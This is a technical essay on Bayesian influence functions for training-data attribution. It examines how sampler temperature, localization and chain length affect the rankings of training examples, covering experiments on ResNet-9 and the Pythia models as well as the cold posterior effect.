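The classifier was a ResNet-9, a convolutional network with about two million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Kreer and colleagues scored a tenth of the 47,500 training images under every combination of four values of nβ (100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000) and five values of γ (1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000). The damping ratio ranged from one third to 1,000. They ran each combination with and without a burn-in, 100 initial steps whose samples they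 discarded. To test the scores, they retrained the classifier on random subsets containing about 10% or 30% of the scored images.

The sampler diverged under some combinations of settings and gave no usable scores. Under the other combinations, the LDS was stable with burn-in, as long as the loss along the chain had settled. Two quite different settings also gave similar LDS values for other subset sizes.

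The main retraining test used nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000 and compared the BIF with EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC is a classical influence function that approximates each layer's curvature matrix by a product of two much smaller matrices. TRAK compares gradients after compressing them with random projections. Kreer and colleagues retrained 100 models on random subsets, used all 10,000 test images as queries and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

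The BIF and EK-FAC scored almost equally well on the LDS. EK-FAC was slightly ahead when the set of scored images was large, though by less than the margin of error, and the BIF was slightly ahead when the set was small. Both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. The near tie is surprising because EK-FAC's damping was 0.00000001 and the BIF's damping ratio was 50. Although the methods measure curvature in different units, these numbers play the same role in the first-order formula, so flat directions should have counted far more for EK-FAC than for the BIF.

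The random seed made a larger difference. For any one seed, the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity had similar LDS values, but these values varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. In either case, anyone comparing two temperatures should test both against the same retrained models, so that a difference between seeds isn't mistaken for an effect of temperature.

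### Why a stable LDS doesn't guarantee a stable list

An engineer who traces a behaviour to its data usually reads the top of the list of scores for one query. The LDS doesn't measure whether that list stays the same. In Kreer and colleagues' version, it measures how well the predictions order the queries by loss, for one retrained model at a time. The following invented scores show what this can miss:

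| Query | Loss covariances of A, B, C, D under setting 1 | Loss covariances of A, B, C, D under setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| 2 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Suppose each retraining subset contains two of the four examples. For any two, the scores add up to between 19 and 23 for query 1, between 11 and 15 for query 2, and between 3 and 7 for query 3. Both settings predict the same order of losses for every subset, so they have the same LDS regardless of the losses measured after retraining. But setting 2 reverses the ranking of the training examples for each query.

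Something similar can happen with real data if some queries are much harder than others. How well a method predicts may then depend mostly on the total of each query's scores, and little on how that total is divided among the training examples. A method that gave every training example the same score for a given query could do well on this test without identifying which examples matter.

The original version of the LDS, which orders subsets for one query at a time, would detect the reversal in the table. However, sets of predictions with similar scores can still disagree widely. If two sets each have an ordinary correlation of 0.3 with the retraining results, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.82 (2 × 0.3² − 1) to 1. When a subset contains hundreds of images, exchanging the ten highest-scoring examples for the next ten may hardly change the subset's total score.

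There is little direct evidence about how the settings change the lists of most influential examples. On Inception-v1, a larger image classifier, the BIF and EK-FAC chose the same top training image for three of the four queries that Kreer and colleagues show. Using the language model Pythia-2.8B, they also searched 400 texts for those that most influenced an assistant's statement of its objectives. Neither method's top texts were easy to interpret. The researchers report that EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when repeated with identical settings, and that the BIF was more consistent even when they changed its settings. This is encouraging, but the observation covers only one query and doesn't show how many top examples the lists share.

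### The language model

For the language-model test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on English Wikipedia text. They scored 4,096 training sequences of 1,024 tokens each, using 256 other sequences as queries. They also trained 100 models on random halves of the training set.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
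| BIF at its best setting | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Here the LDS was sensitive to the settings. The BIF's 0.110 was the best result of a wide search, so a user without retrained models to tune against should expect a lower value. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 retrained models, each average has a standard error of only about 0.01, and the choice of random subsets is unlikely to explain the BIF's lower score.

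Gradient similarity did better than every BIF setting in the search. This seems odd because, according to the first-order formula, a very large γ makes the BIF rank examples as gradient similarity does. With perfect sampling of the same weights, some setting should therefore have come close to 0.198. The search may not have reached a large enough γ, or the problem could lie outside β and γ. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models. They also let only the attention weights vary in this experiment, whereas EK-FAC can cover every linear layer.

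The researchers tried two ways of turning token losses into a score for a whole text. One averages the losses over each text and then correlates the averages, and the other computes a covariance for every pair of tokens and averages the covariances. Both gave the same LDS, so this choice doesn't explain the deficit.

### The published settings side by side

The table below lists six published settings and adds the damping ratio and, in the last column, the standard deviation of a weight that the loss doesn't constrain (1/√γ).

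| Work | Use | nβ | γ | Damping ratio | Spread per unconstrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues | Inception-v1, example images | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, scores per token | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia models of several sizes, speed test | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Kreer and colleagues | ResNet-9, retraining test | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 |
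| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-14M, retraining test | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.0045 |
| *Patterning in Practice* | Gemma 2 9B reward model | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 0.0045 |

The damping effect of each ratio in this table depends on the model's curvature, so a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean stronger damping. If one network has most of its relevant curvature near 1,000 and another near 10, a ratio of 100 has little effect on the first but damps the second almost completely.

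The effect of a given ratio also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying every loss by 10 multiplies every curvature by 10, so the ratio must also grow tenfold to keep the same ranking. A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the preferred answer, which is about 0.69 if it gives both answers equal probability. A language model's loss on a text is the sum or average of hundreds of token losses. A ratio of 50 therefore need not have the same effect on both models.

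Differences between models can't explain all of the variation in these ratios. Kreer and colleagues used ratios of 3.5 and 10 on Pythia-2.8B, although they also let different sets of weights vary. The published range is wider for Pythia-14M. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with nβ values of 256 and 1,024 and γ values of 500 and 1,000, which give ratios between 0.5 and 3.9. Kreer and colleagues used a ratio of 62.5 for the same architecture, which is at least 16 times as large.

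Lee and colleagues found that their results didn't vary substantially among these four combinations. But those results were average correlations between whole classes of tokens, such as opening and closing brackets, tracked during training. Such averages can stay the same even when the ranking of individual tokens changes.

### Does temperature set a resolution?

When different settings give different answers, more than one answer may be right. Kreer and colleagues suggest that β and γ could be used to examine influence at different scales. In their main example, giving more weight to training images of oranges lowers the loss on an image of a lemon according to the BIF, but raises it according to EK-FAC. A similar reversal occurs for a query image of a sea bird.

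They conjecture that both methods are right. At a coarse resolution, any picture of fruit helps the model recognise fruit, but at a fine resolution, pictures of oranges make lemons harder to recognise because the model must tell the two apart. The BIF's settings may have been too coarse to show the second effect, which would also explain why its negative scores were so small. The BIF's lowest scores were typically a tenth the size of its highest, while EK-FAC's lowest and highest were often similar in size.

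The first-order formula can produce this pattern. In the earlier three-example model, the sharp direction can stand for recognising fruit and the flat one for telling lemons from oranges. Example C then behaves like an orange, because it is aligned with the query in the sharp direction and opposed to it in the flat one. The BIF run on these images had a damping ratio of 100, well above the 32 at which C starts to look helpful.

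In this account, the coarseness of the view depends on the damping ratio, not on temperature alone, so lowering nβ gives a coarser view only if γ doesn't fall in proportion.

The curvature term described earlier could also explain why the oranges look helpful. The run used nβ = 10, the lowest value in the table, and a low value gives that term more influence. When the altered copies spread widely, they get worse at many images at once, so the losses on unrelated images rise together and their covariance becomes more positive. This would make oranges look helpful and strongly negative scores rare even if the model had no concept of fruit. Raising nβ to 100 and γ to 10,000, which keeps γ/nβ at 100, could test between the two explanations. The oranges should still look helpful if the resolution account is right, but they may start to look harmful if the curvature term produced the positive sign.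 Errors in EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature could also contribute to the disagreement.

### The theory behind the resolution view

Kreer and colleagues take the idea of resolution from Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). Chen and Murfet put the probability of every continuation after every context into a large matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of patterns, called modes, each with a singular value that measures its strength.

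In the simplest case, a context always leads to the same continuation, and that continuation never follows any other context. The pair forms a mode of its own, whose singular value is the square root of the context's frequency. A context that makes up 1% of all contexts has a singular value of 0.1, and one that makes up 0.01% has a singular value of 0.01. Removing the weakest modes and finding the closest valid probability distribution gives a simplified version of the data that keeps the dominant patterns. Chen and Murfet call this the effective true distribution.

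Their main result concerns the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure that Lau and colleagues designed the localized posterior to estimate. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the average loss of the altered copies exceeds the loss at w∗. Chen and Murfet prove, under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients respond to small modes, that this estimate is insensitive to modes below a threshold. It therefore measures the complexity of the simplified data rather than the full data. They describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial on the structure of the loss landscape.

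This is a theorem about the average loss, and it doesn't carry over directly to influence scores. A rare pattern contributes little to the average loss, but it can dominate the loss on the few examples that contain it. Suppose a pattern occurs in one of 10,000 examples and has a curvature of 100 in those examples, so that it adds only 0.01 to the curvature of the average loss. Compare it with a common pattern that gives the average loss a curvature of 100 along another direction. For each pattern, take a training example and a query whose gradients have length 1 along the pattern's direction:

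| Pattern | Curvature of average loss | Covariance at nβ = 200, γ = 0 | Covariance at nβ = 200, γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00010 |
| Common | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |

Without localization, the rare pair's covariance is 10,000 times that of the common pair. Strong localization reduces this factor to about three. The losses of the examples that contain the rare pattern still vary together, because the data hardly constrain the altered copies along that pattern's direction. A coarse setting therefore reduces the relative weight of rare patterns, but they still affect the score. This calculation, like the earlier ones, relies on the first-order formula.

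Changing the temperature is also safer for the learning coefficient than for the BIF. Chen and Murfet cite a theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe under which the learning coefficient's estimator remains valid if one multiplies the standard β = 1/log n by a constant. They add that researchers have moved away from the standard value because the sampler behaves better at others. These values all give valid estimates of the same learning coefficient, but each defines a different covariance for the BIF, so choosing a temperature to keep the sampler stable also changes what the BIF measures.

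### Sudden changes as temperature varies

The resolution view would be more convincing if different temperatures brought out different structures in the same model. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* tests this by sampling three small models over a wide range of β: a mixture of two Gaussians with opposite means, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a network with ten hidden units. For each model, it tracks a number that summarises the structure in use. For the network, this is the effective number of active units, which is ten if all units contribute equally and one if only one contributes.

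As β rose, the mixture settled on one of its two modes, the regression lost a dimension and the network used fewer effective units. In each model, β times the variance of the structural number peaked near the change. The paper interprets these peaks as marking temperatures at which the posterior is divided between competing structures.

But such a peak can also occur when there is only one structure. Take a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with precision βλ + α, where λ is the curvature of the total loss and α is the prior strength. The squared distance from the centre has variance 2/(βλ + α)², so β times the variance is

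2β/(βλ + α)²

This rises, peaks at β = α/λ and then falls. At the peak, the data begin to constrain the weight more than the prior does, but the posterior hasn't reorganised. The structural measures in the experiments aren't squared distances, but they are also nonlinear in the weights, so a peak alone doesn't prove that the posterior has changed structure. Changes in the averages of these measures are better evidence.

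The same caution applies to influence, because the curvature term in the BIF also has this form. Multiplying it by nβ gives a response that peaks where the damping ratio equals the curvature, even in an ordinary Gaussian model. The three experiments don't include attribution scores. They also sample the whole posterior, while a localized sampler may never reach a competing structure far from w∗.

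### Sign changes during training

There is stronger evidence that influence can change sign as a model moves from broad distinctions to fine ones, but it comes from varying the training time, not the temperature. Lee and colleagues start from a posterior that is divided between two regions, U and V, which represent two stages of learning. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

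P(U) P(V) × (difference in example i's average loss) × (difference in the query's average loss)

where each difference is between U and V. Suppose the model's loss on an example is 0.6 in U and 0.2 in V, while its loss on the query is 0.3 in U and 0.5 in V. If the posterior is split evenly, the extra term is 0.25 × 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.02. With a covariance of 0.01 within each region, the total is −0.01, and the example looks harmful. If 95% of the posterior is in one region, the extra term shrinks to −0.0038 and the example looks helpful. The same example can therefore change sign, with the strongest effect in the middle of a transition.

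Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of eight living things. The data form a hierarchy: plants and animals, then mammals and birds, then individual species. The network learned the broad distinctions first. Extra weight on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but raised it later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds.

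Retraining without the dog and an analytical calculation both gave a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. The loss on the cat changed most when they did this around epoch 6,000, when the dog's measured influence on it was at its peak. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier. These retraining experiments establish that the sign changes occur in the toy model.

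Influence also changed during training in Pythia language models. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to hinder each other. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to change at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate small model, researchers gave such tokens more weight at different times. This sped up the formation of the mechanism for copying repeated patterns much more when they did it just as the mechanism began to form than when they did it earlier. The result supports the claim that timing matters, but it doesn't test each sign change.

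Lee and colleagues also varied the sampler's settings in the toy model, with β from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000. They measured how closely changes in the BIF over training correlated with changes in the retraining effect. A large γ and a small step size gave the closest match, while β mattered less. One likely reason is that a model in the middle of training still has a gradient to follow. With weak localization, the altered copies can follow it towards the next stage, so the scores no longer describe the current one. Lee and colleagues display BIF curves for the settings with the highest correlation, β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000, so settings that haven't been checked against retraining may not match it as closely.

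### From training time to temperature

In the toy model, the order of learning is mathematically linked to the damping ratio. The network learns each distinction as a product of two numbers, a and b, which must reach a target strength s. The loss for each distinction is ½(s − ab)². At the balanced solution, a = b = √s, and the curvature in the direction that changes the product is 2s. The network also learns distinctions with a larger s sooner, so those it learns first have the highest curvature. If a broad distinction has s = 4 and a fine one has s = 1, their curvatures are 8 and 2. In units of typical gradient size, the two have equal weight without damping, but at a damping ratio of 20 the broad one has about three times the weight of the fine one.

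A large ratio at the end of training therefore favours the same distinctions that an early checkpoint does, but it can't always recover the signs that influences had early on. Once the toy network predicts every object perfectly, each loss is at its minimum and all the gradients in the first-order term are zero. Only the curvature term remains in the quadratic approximation. It can't be negative because no loss curves downwards at its minimum, so the dog can't look harmful to the sparrow at any temperature.

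An image's influence can change sign during training, which also complicates the CIFAR-10 test. Kreer and colleagues computed the scores on a model trained for eight epochs, but retrained the comparison models for only one. If an image's influence changes between the first epoch and the eighth, the test compares influence late in training with outcomes from early in training. A setting that emphasises broad distinctions might then do well because it suits the one-epoch models rather than because it describes the eight-epoch model.

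### How to test the resolution view

Some experiments show that covariances over altered copies of a model can guide retraining. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used related covariances to choose which tokens to weight more or less when training a language model with three million parameters. Depending on the direction of the change, the mechanism for copying repeated patterns formed sooner, later or not at all. They note that the link between ordinary training and the Bayesian posterior is still a hypothesis, though such results support it. The results show that a covariance can be useful, but they don't show that covariances at different temperatures all describe the same model correctly.

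A more direct test for the lemon and the oranges would be to add orange images, train several models and check whether the average loss on the lemon rises or falls. The BIF and EK-FAC can both be right about the quantities they each estimate, but at most one can correctly predict the direction of this change.

One can also separate the coarse and fine effects without changing the temperature. Let p(fruit) be the total probability that the classifier gives to all fruit classes. The loss on the lemon then splits exactly into two parts:

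−log p(lemon) = −log p(fruit) − log p(lemon | fruit)

The first part measures whether the model recognises a fruit, and the second whether it picks the right one. Covariances add, so an orange's score splits in the same way. If its loss covariance is 0.05 with the first part and −0.03 with the second, the total is 0.02. The orange looks helpful overall, although it makes lemons harder to tell from other fruit. Both numbers come from the same altered copies, and retraining with more oranges could check each one.

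This split would also test the resolution view. If that view is right, the second covariance should stay negative over a wide range of settings, and only its size relative to the first should change. If the second covariance turns positive when nβ and γ fall by the same factor, the more likely cause is that the warmer copies are getting worse at everything together.

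## Does the sampler reach the distribution that the settings define?

The settings β and γ define a distribution of altered copies, but the copies come from a chain that starts at w∗ and runs for a limited number of steps. The step size, the number of steps, the burn-in and any preconditioning determine how close the chain gets to that distribution. These choices aren't part of the score's definition, but if the chain doesn't reach the distribution, they can change the ranking of training examples, just as β and γ can.

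### How long a chain takes to spread

Consider plain SGLD in a direction along which the training loss is flat. The loss gradient has no component there, so each step multiplies the copy's displacement from w∗ by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise with variance ε. After s steps, the variance of the displacement is approximately

(1/γ)(1 − e^(−εγs))

At first, the variance grows by about ε per step, regardless of γ. It levels off at 1/γ, which is a standard deviation of γ^(−1/2). The relaxation time, over which the influence of an earlier position falls by a factor of e, is 2/(εγ) steps. In a direction with curvature λ, nβλ + γ replaces γ, so directions with higher curvature relax faster.

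Kreer and colleagues list the step size and chain length for each of their experiments, which gives these relaxation times for plain SGLD:

| Run | ε | γ | Relaxation time in flat directions (steps) | Steps per chain, with burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, example images | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,010 |
| ResNet-9, retraining test | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining test | 0.000002 | 50,000 | 20 | 450 |
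| Pythia-2.8B, scores per token | 0.0000008 | 7,000 | 357 | 1,100 |
| Pythia models of several sizes, speed test | 0.000005 | 300 | 1,333 | 500 |

In the speed test, the chains stop well before they relax. After 500 steps, the variance in a flat direction is 53% of its final value, and its average over the whole chain is only 30%. A fully relaxed chain with γ near 1,000 would have the same average variance. With γ = 0, a 500-step chain would have the average variance of a relaxed chain with γ near 800. Lowering γ from 300 to zero would therefore hardly change the copies, because the short chain length, more than γ, keeps them near the starting point.

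Kreer and colleagues report that preconditioned variants of SGLD, such as RMSprop-SGLD, gave better results over a wider range of settings. RMSprop-SGLD divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. If a weight's gradients are typically 0.01, its steps become 100 times as large, and its relaxation time in the speed test falls from 1,333 steps to about 13. This helps most with weights that barely affect the loss, because their gradients are small and plain SGLD is slowest there. It may not help with a flat direction that combines many weights, because the method adjusts each weight separately and their individual gradients can be large. The chain will also sample a different distribution unless the noise matches the new step sizes and the update includes a correction as they change.

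### A short chain can reverse a ranking

The earlier three-example model shows what an unfinished chain does to the scores. In it, A acts along the sharp direction (curvature 100), B along the flatter one (curvature 1), and C's score is A's minus B's. Take the speed test's settings, nβ = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.000005, which give a damping ratio of 10. The table shows the first-order loss covariances, multiplied by 1,000, for many chains of plain SGLD without burn-in:

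| Steps per chain | A | B | C | Order, most helpful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 1.15 | A, C, B |
| 500 | 3.21 | 2.90 | 0.31 | A, B, C |
| 2,000 | 3.54 | 6.44 | −2.90 | B, A, C |
| Target distribution | 3.64 | 9.09 | −5.45 | B, A, C |

The chain relaxes in about 120 steps along the sharp direction but needs about 1,200 along the flatter one. In the distribution that the settings define, B ranks first and C is harmful, but after 500 steps A still ranks above B and C looks helpful. After 100 steps, the ranking matches the one from gradient similarity, because the noise initially spreads the copies equally in every direction. A shorter chain therefore acts like a larger damping ratio, much as stopping an iterative solver early does for classical influence functions.

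### Errors that longer chains don't remove

Larger steps shorten the relaxation time but distort the distribution. In a direction with curvature λ, even an endless chain has a variance that is too large by a factor of

1 / (1 − ε(nβλ + γ)/4)

and the chain diverges if ε(nβλ + γ) exceeds 4. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

Low damping ratios give flat directions more weight, but they also need the longest chains unless preconditioning evens out the differences in curvature. Suppose the user sets ε so that ε(nβλ + γ) equals 1 in the sharpest direction, which makes the variance there a third too large. Flat directions then relax in 2(1 + λ_max/ρ) steps, where λ_max is the largest curvature and ρ is the damping ratio. If λ_max is 1,000, they take 42 steps to relax when ρ is 50, but about 2,000 when ρ is 1.

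Random batches are another source of error, because their gradients differ from the full gradient. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² along some direction, a batch of m examples raises the variance of the noise by a factor of

1 + ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)

For the Pythia-2.8B run, with nβ = 2,000 and m = 64, the noise would double in a direction where σ² is 80. The copies would then spread along that direction as if both the loss and the localization term were half as strong. The effect is usually largest in sharp directions, since gradients tend to vary more there. The extra noise fades as ε shrinks, which is why Welling and Teh's convergence argument requires a shrinking step size.

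### How far the copies moved in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measured how far SGLD chains travel in a billion-parameter language model. It studied the local learning coefficient, not influence scores, and used SGLD without preconditioning. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested sequences.

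A copy counts as still behaving like the original model if it stays within a region where predictions are preserved. Within this region, the average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the original predictions is at most 0.02, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. The change in loss and the movement of the weights are also limited.

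The researchers ran chains of 160 steps with γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the standard settings of a widely used sampling library. They did this for five components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) and for the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each:

| Step size | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Chains that ended inside the region | Median KL divergence at the end |
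|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |

Noise accounts for nearly all of this movement. The flat-direction formula predicts 2.32 times as much displacement at the larger step size as at the smaller one, and the measured medians have the same ratio. Running the sampler for longer would make things worse in any direction that the loss doesn't constrain, because γ = 100 is too weak to keep the copies near the trained model. The formula predicts that longer chains would have moved even farther, to about 7.7 times the typical weight size.

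Although the loss gradient was small compared with the noise, it fine-tuned the model on the test sequences, so the average loss along most chains fell below the starting loss. The estimated learning coefficients were negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, although the true coefficient can't be negative. The same drift would distort influence scores. If the losses on a training example and on the query both fall during this fine-tuning, they vary together for that reason alone.

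Stronger localization keeps the copies close, but it also weakens the relative effect of the loss gradient. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding a chain at 5% of the typical weight size requires γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient then becomes negligible, and the chain samples only the Gaussian around w∗, which they call the prior. Influence scores wouldn't vanish, because two losses can still vary together across copies drawn from a Gaussian. But to first order, the scores would rank training examples as gradient similarity does.

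Raising nβ in proportion to γ would restore the effect of the loss but also make the distribution harder to sample. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues ran a more exact sampler over a wide range of inverse temperatures. In 405 of 630 cases, both the run on the true loss and the matching run on its quadratic approximation passed the convergence check. The failures were concentrated at the lowest temperatures, where the sharpest directions required small steps, and at the largest radius for the feed-forward layers.

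### Restricting the copies directly

Ji and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the copies close. In one, they drew 256 random displacements of a single component from a Gaussian and discarded those outside the region. They then weighted the remaining copies by exp(−τK), where K is the KL divergence from the original predictions and τ plays the role of nβ. This keeps every remaining copy inside the region, but the estimate becomes unreliable at low temperatures, where a few copies receive almost all the weight.

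The other method, Metropolis sampling, mixes the current displacement with fresh Gaussian noise and computes K for the proposed copy on the full set of test sequences. It accepts the proposal if K falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−τ × the increase in K). This rule corrects for proposal size, so the chain has the right distribution in the long run, with no error from step size or random batches. These runs relied on a Gaussian whose radius was a tenth of the typical weight size instead of imposing the region. The chain also has no initial slope to follow, because K is zero at w∗ and can't be negative.

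With τ = 1,000, the results were stable. When the radius or τ was halved or doubled, the new ranking of 18 components had a rank correlation between 0.975 and 1 with the original. Changing the proposal size, which shouldn't affect the result, left all the estimates within their error margins.

The estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to τ and to the square of the radius, as they would if the loss hardly shaped the distribution. Changing either one by a factor of two therefore multiplies every estimate by nearly the same number, so the order can't change much. This stability may not extend to other settings.

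Much larger changes in temperature did affect the results. Ji and colleagues calculated the estimate at different temperatures from the model's curvature, then tested whether changes in the estimate between checkpoints followed changes in the effect of removing a component. For the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, the median partial correlation was 0.56 in the high-temperature limit but 0.09 at a very low temperature.

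The shape of the Gaussian also mattered. The main runs scaled the radius to the typical weight size in each weight matrix. A Gaussian with the same absolute width for every weight, like the γ term in the BIF, produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.72 with the original. The overall widths also differed, so shape may not explain the whole change. But using a single γ for all weights lets small weights change by a larger fraction than large ones, and this choice can affect a ranking as much as the value of γ does.

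### What carries over to influence scores

How the copies move depends on the sampler, the settings and the network, not on what is calculated from them later. The warning about displacement therefore applies to the BIF too, although attribution runs usually have a larger γ. The displacements in Pythia-1B imply a typical weight size of about 0.013, and γ = 50,000 allows a spread of about a third of that. With the speed test's settings, plain SGLD would move the weights by about three times the typical weight size in 500 steps. These figures are rough because weight sizes differ between models and preconditioning changes the path.

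Ji and colleagues' stability result doesn't carry over directly to influence scores. A learning coefficient uses one average loss, and in the quadratic approximation every direction contributes to it with the same sign. An influence score adds positive and negative contributions, so an error in the spread along flat directions can reverse its sign, as it did for C in the table above. No published experiment has tested whether keeping the copies inside a region where predictions are preserved changes the ranking of training examples, or whether preconditioned chains stay inside such a region.

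Even the learning coefficient depends heavily on the settings when its absolute value matters. In the quadratic approximation, its estimate is

½ Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + ρ)

A direction contributes about one half to the estimate if its curvature is far above the damping ratio and almost nothing if it is far below. If curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, the estimate would fall by the same amount for each tenfold increase in γ. In Pythia-1B, the dependence was steeper, with the estimate growing about fourfold for each tenfold decrease in the ratio and not levelling off.

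In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) dealt with this sensitivity by keeping the sampler's settings fixed in all runs and interpreting only relative values. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes to new data only much later. With their step size of 0.0001 and γ = 5, plain SGLD has a relaxation time of 4,000 steps in flat directions, but each chain had only 700 steps. The estimates were still informative, because the coefficient, averaged over 100 training runs, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new data improved.

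A chain that hasn't reached the target distribution can therefore still be used to compare checkpoints if the settings stay the same. Ranking a single model's training examples is harder, because each example depends on a different mix of sharp and flat directions. If the chain underestimates the spread in some directions more than in others, the error differs between examples, and keeping the settings fixed doesn't cancel it.

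The sampler may not be guaranteed to converge for singular models. Kreer and colleagues warn that the standard results for SGLD may not hold for deep networks and that a systematic bias may follow. They cite *From Global to Local*, a benchmark for local posterior sampling by Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025). Taking more draws reduces random error but would not remove such a bias.

### Checks that a user can run

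The most common check is to plot the loss along the chain and see whether it levels off. The loss levelled off in the runs that gave the image classifier a stable LDS. But in an earlier set of runs by Ji and colleagues, the average loss was still rising between the first and second half of the retained draws in about 90% of cases.

A level loss doesn't by itself show that the sampler has reached the target distribution, because the sharp directions can dominate the loss and they relax first. It helps to plot the squared distance from w∗ as well. Most directions are flat, so this distance keeps growing until the flat directions have relaxed too.

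Without enough burn-in, a shared trend can also create covariance. All chains start at w∗, and many losses rise as the copies move away. If a training example's loss rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 during a run while the query's rises from 1.0 to 1.6, the trend alone contributes 0.4 × 0.6/12 = 0.02 to their covariance. One remedy is to discard more initial steps. Another is to subtract from each loss its average over all chains at that step before calculating the covariance.

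Standard statistics for comparing chains can detect further problems. The statistic R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 if the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the draws from the chains. Ji and colleagues required four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 and effective sample sizes of at least 400.

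For influence scores, these tests should use the product of the two losses' deviations from their means, since the covariance is the average of this product. The chains should also start from different points, such as random draws from the localizing Gaussian. Otherwise they can agree simply because none has moved far from w∗.

The effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of draws. With the ResNet-9 settings, a plain SGLD chain keeps 95% of its displacement in flat directions from one step to the next. If two losses vary mainly along such directions, the 400 draws estimate their covariance about as precisely as 20 independent draws would. For two unrelated losses, the estimated correlation would then typically be off by about 0.2. Errors of this size matter when reading the top ten training examples for a single query.

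Changing the sampler without changing its target gives a more direct test. Doubling the number of steps at the same ε shows whether the chain was too short. Halving ε and doubling the steps keeps the total movement roughly the same, so a change in the scores points to an error from step size or batch noise. In both cases, one should compare the lists of top examples as well as the LDS.

One should also check that the copies still behave like the original model. In Ji and colleagues' runs with very weak localization, the average loss of the fully trained Pythia-1B rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that guessing uniformly among all tokens would give. Covariances over such copies describe a model that has lost nearly all its abilities, even if the chains agree well.

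A final control, which Ji and colleagues also used, repeats the run with identical noise but without the loss gradient. The difference between the two runs shows how much the training data as a whole shape the distribution. If the ranking stays the same without the gradient, neither β nor the curvature of the training loss affects it. If the copies also stay close to w∗, gradient similarity would give nearly the same ranking with much less computation.

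## Why do cold posteriors often predict better, and is data augmentation the cause?

The user has to choose a temperature even if the sampler converges perfectly. One natural way is to sample models at several temperatures, average the predictions at each one, and keep the temperature that predicts new data best. Researchers who did this with Bayesian neural networks often found that the best temperature T was below 1, a result known as the cold posterior effect. Whether this result can guide the choice of temperature for attribution depends on why cooling improves prediction.

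### The effect and why it troubled Bayesians

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled models from the posteriors of two networks, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) that classified CIFAR-10 images and a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the sampled models' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the cold ensemble beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

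If the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, the posterior at T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, so T = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, though each was observed only once, and sharpening the prior to match. The improvement in predictions therefore suggested a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. It also raised doubts about years of work on better approximations to the posterior, which are of little use if the exact posterior predicts badly.

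Researchers cooled posteriors before the practice had a name. Wenzel and colleagues list several earlier papers that did so, one of them because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

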